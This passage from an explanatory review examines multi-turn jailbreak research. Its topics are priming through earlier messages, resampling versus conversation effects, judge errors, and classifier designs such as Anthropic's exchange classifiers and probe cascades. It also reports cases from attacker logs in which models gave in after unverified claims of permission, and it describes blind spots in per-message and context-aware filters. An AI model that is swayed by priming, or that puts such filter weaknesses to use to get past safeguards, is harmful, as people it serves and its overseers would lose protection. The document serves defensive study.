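*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, September 2026) is the closest follow-up to the five conversations. Husieva and Alvarez used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, and three automated attack methods. They trained on 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless goal on the same topic, and tested on a separate set.

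Husieva and Alvarez tested how well a direction in the model's activations could separate attack conversations from harmless ones at early, middle and late stages. The separation improved as the conversations went on. It was generally best with the full history, and worse when they removed the history or merged it into a single message. They conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by hiding harm from the model. The directions for harmfulness were also only weakly related to the directions that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which they use as a rough stand-in for refusal.

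The two studies measured different things, so their conclusions may be compatible even though they sound like opposites. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a probe trained on single-turn text to read the model's reply. Husieva and Alvarez read the user's message, and got their best results with directions learned from multi-turn conversations. Information about harm may well be present in a form that a probe trained on single-turn text doesn't detect.

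Good separation also doesn't measure how strong the signal is. In an invented example, single harmful requests score about 0.9 on some internal scale, harmless ones score about 0.1, and the model refuses above 0.5. In long conversations, harmful requests score between 0.3 and 0.4 and harmless ones between 0.1 and 0.2. The signal is then much weaker than for a single harmful request, but a detector could still separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, while the model refused none of the harmful requests.

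If this is what happens, the explanation based on appearances and the one based on training describe the same failure. The earlier messages make the request less like the examples the model learned to refuse, so the model doesn't refuse, even though it still represents the conversation differently from a harmless one. This seems the most plausible reading of the two studies together, but neither tested it directly.

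The follow-up has weaknesses too. Husieva and Alvarez point out that later messages in an attack may simply be more explicit, which would make the conversations easier to separate. Directions learned from one attack method worked less well on the others, so they probably capture something about the style of each attack as well as the harm. The results are correlational, like those from the five conversations.

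### Long conversations without an attacker

The weakness can appear without an attacker. After cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The statement doesn't include a failure rate.

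A history that makes the request look harmless doesn't easily explain this example, because the user has said openly that they are in danger, which ought to make the model more careful. Salmani and Lewis's simulated conversations also began with an openly harmful request, and the replies still became less safe as the conversations got longer. More likely explanations for cases like these are that the model continues the tone of its own replies and that its refusal training included too few long conversations. OpenAI doesn't say in the statement which of these it thinks is responsible.

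OpenAI has since changed the service and the training. About a week after the statement, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply. By October, OpenAI was rerouting some conversations to safer models. It had also built a test from long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

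OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training that teaches the model to use earlier signs of distress or harmful intent when it interprets a later request. In tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Priming exploits the fact that a model's answers depend on earlier messages, and training can use the same dependence to make the model more cautious.

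If the training explanation is right, broader training should also help against deliberate attacks, and some evidence suggests that it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that new robustness training made GPT-6 Astra much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. In one test, Astra resisted automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns better than earlier models did, even though these attackers differed considerably from the ones OpenAI had used in training. It also did better in conversations about self-harm and violence where typically no single message reveals the user's intent.

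Astra differs from its predecessor in many other ways, so these results can't show how much of the improvement came from the robustness training. They do show that findings from 8-billion-parameter models of 2024 may overstate how easily a current model can be jailbroken. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the filters it uses in production, so the scores measure the model's own resistance. In the multi-turn test, where an attacker had *n* attempts, the model passed only if it avoided unsafe help in all of them.

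## How much do the early messages add beyond repeated tries?

A long conversation lets an attacker build on earlier messages, but it also gives them more attempts. A model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth, even if the earlier messages had no effect. When researchers find that attacks succeed more often in long conversations than in single messages, the extra attempts may therefore explain the difference.

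If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If an unprimed request succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, in ten independent tries and about 88% in twenty. A priming attack that makes ten attempts and works 65% of the time is therefore no better than repeating the unprimed request ten times.

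Priming messages don't count as tries, because they don't ask for anything harmful. But attack programs usually also reword requests, back up after refusals, and start over, and researchers usually count the attack as a success if any attempt works.

### Half an hour per tester

In 2024, researchers mostly tested defences with automated, single-message attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) instead asked experienced human testers to attack four defences through a chat window. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers. All four defences, including circuit breakers, were built on Llama-3-8B. The testers used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection.

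The testers succeeded on more than 70% of the requests against defences with reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks. On the three defences that the team could test both ways, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. The team collected 537 successful conversations into a public dataset.

These results showed that the defences were much weaker than their developers had reported, but they didn't show that the early messages were the reason. Up to three people attempted each request, with 30 minutes each and no limit on the number of messages. The average successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes, enough time for many tries. The testers could also adapt to each refusal better than many automated attacks can. Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison.

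About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. The study didn't test how the same people would have done with single messages, though the researchers suggest that experiment for future work. The testers labelled each success with one of seven main tactics, only one of which consists of turns that look harmless on their own.

### The resampling argument

In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues found that multi-turn attacks did about as well as single-turn attacks sampled several times, once they accounted for an attacker's ability to learn from how the model refuses during a conversation. They ran automated attacks on GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models, using StrongREJECT, a benchmark that grades how much a reply helps with a harmful request.

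They describe how success grows with the number of tries *k* by fitting the curve

*S*(*k*) = *A* − *B*·exp(−*ck*).

*A* is the ceiling that success approaches after many tries, *B* is the distance from that ceiling at *k* = 0, and *c* sets how quickly the curve rises. The formula for independent tries is a special case with *A* = *B* = 1 and *c* = −ln(1 − *p*), which is about 0.105 when *p* is 10%.

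A ceiling below 1 makes sense if some requests never work. Suppose half of all requests succeed on 20% of tries and the other half never do. The average success rate is still 10% on the first try but only 45% after ten, because repetition doesn't help with the second half. This is the same curve with *A* = *B* = 0.5 and *c* ≈ 0.223.

This flattening appears in real data. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran scripted multi-turn conversations up to ten times each. In one older set, Llama Guard judged 1.9% of conversations successful against GPT-4.1-mini on the first try and 4.4% within ten tries. Independent tries with equal odds would have reached about 17%. When they replayed the Scale AI conversations on Llama-3.1-8B, success rose from 49% to 78%, while the simple formula predicts nearly 100%. So the 65% in the opening example is an upper limit for an average success rate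 of 10%, and requests that differ in difficulty will fall short of it.

Resampling the same attack can bring success closer to the curve's ceiling but can't raise the ceiling. A comparison can therefore check whether related early turns raise it. If they do, they are making some requests succeed that would otherwise have failed however often the attacker asked.

Even if priming and repeated tries work equally well against a model, priming may work better against a service with filters. Someone who sends an openly harmful request ten times gives the input filter ten chances to catch it. If the filter misses half of such messages and its misses are independent, all ten get through only about once in a thousand times. Priming may need only one request that the filter could recognise, and even that request may look harmless. The resampling argument is therefore mainly about what weakens the model's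 refusals, and it doesn't make the blind spot of per-message filters less important.

### Equal budgets and stricter judges

If the number of tries matters this much, an attack's success rate should depend heavily on how many exchanges, retries and restarts it is allowed. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five published multi-turn attacks, four models and 159 HarmBench requests. Each attack first ran with its developers' settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model. Then all five ran under the same limits of ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts.

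The smaller budget lowered success rates by up to 36 points. Across the 20 combinations of attack and model, the average drop was about 15 points, though the rates for some attacks hardly changed.

The choice of judge made an even bigger difference. Requiring three automated judges to agree, instead of relying on the one that came with each attack, lowered success rates by about 32 percentage points on average and by as much as 69. Combined with the limited budget, this lowered one attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 81% to 11%.

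In a benchmark that compared five multi-turn attacks under equal conditions, the way an attack wrote its messages mattered more than how it retried or changed direction. Success therefore depends on more than the number of tries, but wording matters in single-turn attacks too. Repeating one fixed strategy with fresh random sampling eventually did about as well as working through a prepared set of different strategies, which fits the resampling argument. Because all five attacks used several turns, the benchmark can't show whether a conversation works better than the same number of separate messages.

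### Single messages against conversations

Song and colleagues compared the first-try success of scripted conversations and single-turn attacks with the same harmful aims. Their benchmark contains 10,389 conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 aims, and another program wrote the single-turn attacks. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single messages had done worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to about 45 percentage points.

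The comparison used first tries and messages written in advance, so repeated runs and learning from refusals can't explain this gap. But the choice of attacks might, because the multi-turn conversations were selected for having already worked on test models, while the single-turn attacks came from a different program. Picking out the categories with the lowest single-turn rates also makes the largest gaps look bigger, since some of those rates were probably low by chance.

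*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a comparison of 15 commercial models from the network company Cisco, has a similar problem. Multi-turn attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, and single-turn attacks between 2% and 65%. The success rate rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% with multi-turn attacks for GPT-5.4, and from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro.

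Repeated tries could produce these large increases. At GPT-5.4's single-turn rate, about ten independent tries would give 25%, and at Gemini's rate, about seven would give 73%. It would take more tries if some requests never work. Repetition may not have caused the increases, but their size alone doesn't rule it out.

Three Amazon models were more vulnerable to the single-turn attacks than to the multi-turn ones. Against Nova Lite, for example, about 64% of the single-turn attacks succeeded, compared with 29% of the multi-turn ones. This is probably because the two collections of attacks differ in ways that suit different models, not because conversation in general makes these models safer. If so, the gap between the two success rates doesn't measure the effect of extra turns for any of the 15 models. Conley and Chang call their design comparative rather than causal.

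### Signs that the history matters

In the simulated conversations that Salmani and Lewis ran, the share of safe replies, measured separately at each depth, fell as the conversations got deeper. Repeated tries alone wouldn't cause that decline. If each turn were an independent try, the model would be equally likely to give a harmful reply at every turn, and only the chance of at least one harmful reply would grow.

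Something about those conversations changed the odds. It may have been the history, but the simulated user also changed its wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues' measurements inside a model suggest that history matters, but five conversations are too few to show how much it adds to the success rate.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested this another way in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They took successful automated attacks of up to five turns, deleted user messages from the beginning, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. For attacks of three or more turns, roughly the last half of the messages was enough on average to reach about the same score as the full attack. For two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough more than half the time.

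Many early messages were therefore unnecessary once the attack had been found, although they may have helped the attacking program work out what to ask later. In the other cases, the last message alone did not reproduce the result, which suggests that some earlier turns contributed. But each shortened conversation is a new try, so a short version might succeed by luck, and one that usually works might fail. Running every version many times would give a better estimate of how much each early turn adds.

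### When the judge is wrong

Most of these studies use a language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. The judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated tries, so an attack that makes many tries can look dangerous even if it never produces a harmful reply. Suppose every reply is harmless, but the judge labels 2% of them harmful. If its mistakes are independent, then after 50 tries per request it will have recorded at least one success for about 64% of requests (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

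*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human-checked labels on replies from four open models under five kinds of single-turn attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. This was a hard test because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already called harmful, which excluded most of the easily judged plain refusals. The judges' reports of success therefore need checking, but the result doesn't mean that they do this badly on all replies.

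In one example, the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on a very large number of random tries. It dropped to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people had confirmed. The researchers recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. If people confirm 30% of positive verdicts, the chance that at least one of five is a real success is about 83%, again assuming independent mistakes.

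*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) finds that repeated sampling is much more effective than a single try, even after correcting for the judge's false positives.

For research on priming, it matters most whether the judge makes different mistakes on different kinds of reply. Song and colleagues' results show how much these mistakes can vary. On the same conversations with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Llama Guard counted 83% as successes and a judge from OpenAI counted 27%. People checked a sample and found that Llama Guard had flagged 60% of this model's harmless replies. The OpenAI judge had flagged none of them, but it agreed with people only 13% of the time, so it must have missed most of the harmful replies. Llama Guard flagged only 2% of the harmless replies from Llama-3.1-8B.

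A judge that more readily flags replies as harmful when they come from long conversations would make priming look stronger than it is, and one that misses harm spread over several turns would make it look weaker. Requiring several judges to agree, as in MT-JailBench, is stricter but not necessarily more accurate, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes wrong even when they were nearly unanimous.

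### A comparison that would isolate priming

To measure what the early messages add, researchers would keep the final request and the number of tries the same and vary only the earlier messages. They would send the request with no earlier messages, after unrelated ones and after related ones, starting a new conversation for each try. The results below are invented for one request and assume that the tries are independent.

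| Earlier turns | One try | Ten tries | Fifty tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| Unrelated | 12% | 72% | over 99% |
| Related | 25% | 94% | over 99% |

On a single try, unrelated early turns raise the success rate by two points over no early turns, which is the effect of having any conversation at all. Related turns add another 13 points, which is the effect of their content. After fifty tries, all three success rates are too close to 100% to show these effects. Researchers should therefore report the success rate on a single try, or at each number of tries, as well as the rate after many tries.

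The unrelated turns need to be as long as the related ones and contain equally cooperative replies, because length alone can affect both models and detectors. Researchers also need to fix the messages in advance, so that the attacker can't adapt to refusals in only one group. They should include conversations that fail, because keeping only those that have already worked would exaggerate the effect of the early messages. Ideally, people would grade the replies without knowing which group they came from, but this is difficult when a reply makes sense only alongside the earlier messages.

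*Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) describes a design close to this one, for cybersecurity questions. Its main comparison uses 50 ambiguous requests and eight models. Each model gets each request in an empty conversation, after two invented exchanges in which the assistant refused, and after two in which it agreed to help. A test with 20 requests also includes an unrelated earlier conversation about resetting a password.

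Each model gets one attempt per condition, so no condition benefits from extra tries. But one attempt can't show how likely a model is to answer a particular request. The right answer to an ambiguous request may also depend on the earlier messages. A test of priming would also need requests that are clearly harmful whatever came before, and many samples of each.

### What attackers do in practice

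Outside these benchmarks, Cisco researchers steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini past their safeguards within five turns, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026). Real attackers often seem to need less. In *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, analyzed logs that attackers' AI coding tools had left behind. Talos reported that most of the attackers got models to comply without sophisticated techniques. Often they claimed to have permission or to own the systems involved, and the models didn't check.

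Some of this overlaps with priming, since a claim to own a server can prime the model if it comes before the request. In one case, a model warned that a bulk-mail campaign was close to phishing, then withdrew the objection after the user claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former customers. Other attackers split risky work across separate sessions, which is priming only if the sessions share context.

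In one case, the earlier messages also hurt the attacker's chances by making the model more cautious. The attacker asked for tools to test the defences of a home network, and the model built the basic version. As later messages revealed that the attacker controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, the model began to object and kept objecting, but it had already delivered something useful.

Talos doesn't give a success rate for each method, so we can't tell from the logs how often a claim of permission works or how many tries it takes. The logs also come from attackers who made mistakes and left records behind, and more careful attackers may work differently.

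## Is it enough to show the filter the whole conversation?

Per-message filters miss priming because they never receive the earlier turns, so the obvious fix is to include them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested a step in that direction on a large scale by replacing two separate filters with one that evaluates each reply together with the text that led to it.

### One classifier for both sides

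In 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of guard models in which one checks inputs and the other checks outputs. It trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemicals on the strictest control list. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Because each classifier judged only the input or only the output, the pair could miss harm that is apparent only from reading both together.

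Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes its reply, it scores the new tokens in batches, together with the prompt. If the score crosses the threshold at any point, the system blocks the rest of the reply. To avoid processing the prompt again for every batch, the system stores its earlier computation and processes only the new tokens. The team's existing input classifier worked without special training when they gave it the reply as well.

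An exchange classifier that received only the latest prompt would still miss harm that depends on earlier turns. Cunningham and colleagues say their classifier judges replies in their "full conversational context", which suggests that it also receives the earlier turns.

### Thirteen failures against two

To compare the designs, Anthropic paid outside testers to break them, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a list of key points. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers to more than five of the questions each scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's. For a fair comparison, Anthropic set both systems to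 refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

The testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by slightly more than half, from about 0.019 to about 0.009 per thousand queries. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

These counts are small, so a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two systems were equally easy to break and each discovery were independent. But the discovery times also favour the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported spending 27 hours on average to find them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

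The two systems also differed in more than the context they saw. The older one guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, though the researchers think this made little difference because the classifiers matter most. The size of the classifiers is a bigger concern. The older system checked replies with a small model, while the exchange classifier used a larger one, Claude Haiku 3.5, which is why it cost more to run. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from using a more capable model to read the replies, rather than from showing it the prompt.

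### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the large classifier on all of them wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger one. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier, because a flag only triggers a check by the larger one.

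The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average. In practice, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but a newer second-stage model and more efficient software would have cut compute threefold even without the small classifier.

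The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. The guarded model already computes activations for each token, so the probe only has to weigh them. If *a*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, the simplest such probe gives

P(harmful) = σ(*W* · *a*ₜ + *b*),

where *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

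Training such a probe raises a problem that also matters for priming. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two replies to the book club begin with the same plot summary, and only one goes on to name the murderer. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the summary, even though it is harmless. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. The probe could then score the summary as harmless and raise its score once the reply named the murderer. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag.

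The probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The true figure may be higher, because the test counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the reply at any point, even near the end. The probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes.

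In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether to block the exchange. The team ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The results for all four systems are below, with the cost of the older design set to 100.

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refused traffic |
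|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic. It usually compares the current refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, a drop of 87%. But the table gives a rate of only 0.073% for the version of the older design that the team rebuilt for this study. Refusals fell by about a third against that version, so most of the drop from 0.38% must have come from something other than reading both sides of the conversation together.

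Reading the exchange seems to have made the classifiers harder to beat. Together, the three newer systems had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. These results don't show how the newer systems compare with each other. Testing found only one vulnerability in the final system, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand queries, above the older design's rate. The team also changed the rewards and half the questions before testing the last two systems.

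### What the bounty hunters weren't looking for

All of these tests concerned weapons of mass destruction, a subject with fairly clear limits and a recognisable vocabulary. Harassment and fraud may be harder to classify, because the words used in them often appear in harmless conversations too.

The tests also didn't isolate priming, because testers could use any method and the results don't separate attacks that depended on earlier turns from the rest. The rewards favoured methods that worked on nearly all the questions, but someone who primes a model may want only one answer. An attack that got one answer out of eight would not have counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The bounty testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but expert testers outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

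If the first stage of a cascade misses an exchange, the more accurate classifier never processes it, however much history it could have read. In the final system, that first stage is a probe. Its input is promising, since the guarded model computes its activations from the whole conversation, and Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. But in the five conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, a probe trained on single-turn exchanges scored the same harmful reply as less harmful as they restored more of the history. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe differently and read every layer, which may help, but they don't report that test.

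### When harmless text changes the verdict

A guard model that reads the conversation history *h* can be influenced by it, because it generates its verdict as a continuation of that text. The probability that it writes "unsafe" therefore depends on *h*, just as the chat model's probability of refusing does.

The best evidence that this matters comes from retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, took 6,795 harmful queries and attached five Wikipedia passages to each. The passages were harmless and didn't make the queries any safer, so a reliable guard model should have given the same verdict with and without them. The researchers called the share of verdicts that changed the flip rate:

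flip rate = (number of cases where the verdict changed) / (number of cases).

The tests covered Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two open models from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. As input filters, the five models changed their verdicts in 3% to 24% of cases when the passages were added, with an average of 10.9%. On average, 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing 24% of its verdicts. About nine in ten of those changes were from right to wrong, so it missed roughly 19 more of every 100 harmful queries than it did without the passages.

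To test output filters, the researchers kept each reply the same and varied only whether the guard model was given the passages along with the question. Across about 54,000 replies, verdicts changed in 5% to 15% of cases, averaging 8.4%. People checked 150 of these changes and judged 64% to be for the worse. A model's stability could depend on its role, as GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable input filter but the least stable output filter.

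Length explains little of this. One passage changed 12.4% of GPT-oss-20B's verdicts on replies, and eight passages changed 15.5%. Random passages also changed verdicts, though slightly less often than relevant ones for most of the output filters. Part of the effect may therefore come from the unfamiliar format in which the software combines the documents with the question. Letting the OpenAI models reason for longer helped only a little, as did telling guard models about the added context.

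Earlier turns, like these passages, are harmless text placed next to the text the filter has to judge. They could well have a stronger effect, because the user chooses them and they include the model's own cooperative replies. But guard models may have seen far more conversations than RAG prompts in training, and a familiar format might disturb them less. She et al. tested no chat histories, so their flip rates can't show which is true. Flip rates would also mean something different for chat histories, because a Wikipedia passage should never change the verdict on a harmful query, but an earlier turn sometimes should, which is why the filter is shown it.

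### Judges that keep their first opinion

A filter can also fail by ignoring context that should change its verdict. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models as safety judges, three of them built for that purpose. They wrote 194 prompts around slang and events from after July 2024, which most of the judges were unlikely to know. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 combines how many unsafe prompts the judges catch with how often their flags are right. Explanations that belonged to other prompts made no notable difference.

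So the judges did use context when it filled a gap in their knowledge. In a second set of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explaining local terms didn't consistently help, probably because most judges already knew them. The judges kept their verdicts on over 70% of these prompts. The explanations didn't change the correct answer, and many of the original verdicts were right, so keeping a verdict wasn't necessarily a mistake.

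The judges failed more clearly when the researchers changed the safety policy. One version made any mention of self-harm acceptable and any mention of sexual content unacceptable. Another banned even neutral information on the listed subjects. On the multilingual prompts, over 15% of verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed about 5%. When the researchers removed the word "safety" and asked for category 1 or 2 under the same definitions, the judges adapted more than twice as well. Most also did well at applying an invented rule that banned only ball sports, so misunderstanding the instructions can't be the whole explanation. The judges seem to have learned a fixed standard for what counts as unsafe, and new instructions that contradict it have little effect.

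This doesn't necessarily contradict She and colleagues, whose guard models changed their verdicts too readily, because a guard model could easily change its verdict over an irrelevant paragraph and still keep it despite a relevant fact. Alloula and colleagues measured overall performance when they tested irrelevant context, and a judge's score can stay level while individual verdicts change in both directions. Even with over 70% of verdicts unchanged, as many could have changed as She and colleagues observed. Alloula and colleagues also added just a brief explanation, while She and colleagues added passages of at least 1,000 characters.

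For priming, judges' failure to change their verdicts when the context changes may be the more serious fault. A filter that reads the history has to find an ordinary-looking last message harmful because of something said earlier. Alloula and colleagues found that judges changed their verdicts least on prompts made of common words, where they had the most prior knowledge. A primed request that looks ordinary is likely to be this kind of prompt. However, the study changed the definition of safety, which is a different kind of context from an earlier turn, and it included no conversations with the model.

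### Guilt by association

Context can also lead a filter to block harmless text. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompts and replies from seven Southeast Asian countries, tested Llama Guard 3 on the replies with and without their prompts. When the prompt was harmful, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies if it could see the prompt and 1% if it couldn't. Apparently, the filter is more likely to flag a polite refusal when it can see the request being refused.

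Hiding the prompt from Llama Guard still did more harm than good. Among harmful replies to harmful prompts, the share where the filter recognised the prompt as harmful but passed the reply rose from 16% to 26%. Seeing the prompt helped the filter, though some of the extra detections may have been triggered by the prompt rather than by the content of the reply.

Priming usually involves the opposite case, an innocent-looking prompt followed by a harmful reply. Llama Guard got over 99% of these pairs wrong, often labelling both halves safe. Hiding the prompt changed little, so the main problem was that the filter missed the harm in the replies themselves. The 99% figure also partly reflects the scoring. The benchmark labels content "sensitive" if annotators disagreed about it, and counts sensitive prompts as safe but sensitive replies as harmful. A pair in which both halves are debatable therefore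 counts as a safe prompt with a harmful reply. All of the exchanges were single-turn, so they don't show how several harmless turns would affect the filter.

One sensible response to all three studies is to check the reply twice, once with the history and once without, and block it if either check flags it. A harmless history then can't prevent the system from blocking a reply that would be flagged on its own. If each check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, the two together wrongly flag at most 0.2%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an exchange classifier could work alongside an output-only one in this way, but they chose the simpler design of using only the exchange classifier.

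### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic has described in unusual detail how its classifiers combine prompt and reply, but its paper on the new system doesn't specify how many turns or tokens of a conversation the deployed version reads. The researchers cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens for one set of offline tests, and the live service may use a different limit. In a long chat, the live limit would determine whether the opening messages reach the second-stage classifier.

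OpenAI has also used a two-stage design. Cunningham and colleagues cite its 2025 documentation for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, in which a fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology and, if it does, a second classifier that uses more compute judges it. A topic check has one advantage over a check for suspicious behaviour in catching priming, because even a friendly, innocent discussion of biology would trigger the second stage. However, it would also send many more harmless conversations there.

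OpenAI has more recently described systems that read a lot of context, but for other purposes. In July 2026, it described a monitor for long agent sessions that observes "the entire trajectory" of the agent's work and can pause it. The monitor looks for a model bypassing the user's limits, not a user misleading the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar cascade for internal traffic, with activation probes followed by a model that reviews the activity and then an agent that investigates it.

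ChatGPT can carry context from one conversation into another. In rare, high-risk cases, a separate model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which OpenAI calls safety summaries and keeps for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some apparently contain mistakes that would carry over into later conversations. They inform the model's replies but don't feed a separate blocking filter. So far, they cover self-harm and violence towards others, and OpenAI says it may extend the approach to biology or cybersecurity.

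Even a complete description of these designs would leave some doubt about what reaches the filter in practice. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. The Drupal filters that received a whole chat but checked only its end had this kind of bug.

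## How can risk be scored as a conversation goes on?

A filter can score each turn as it arrives and keep a running summary of the scores, rather than reread the whole conversation before each decision. It intervenes when the summary crosses a threshold. Researchers call this stateful scoring, and it is one way to build the history-based score in Mishra and colleagues' definition. How well it works depends on what the turn scores measure and how the filter combines them.

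### Averages, maximums and sums

Suppose the book club's filter scores each turn from 0 to 1 for how much it might help someone identify the murderer. One member asks two pointed questions about the suspects, which score 0.3 each, and leaves. Another asks ten such questions in a row. A third chats about the novel for forty turns that score 0.1 each.

| Conversation | Average | Maximum | Sum | Sum above 0.15 per turn |
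|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pointed questions | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Ten pointed questions | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Forty turns of chat | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0 |

Only the ten questions should worry the club. The average can't distinguish them from two such questions, because ten scores of 0.3 have the same average as two. A long harmless opening would lower the average even further. Taking the maximum is the same as checking each turn separately, so it also misses slow accumulation. The sum grows with every pointed question, but it also grows during honest chat, so the forty harmless turns have the highest total. Any threshold on the sum would stop every conversation that went on long enough.

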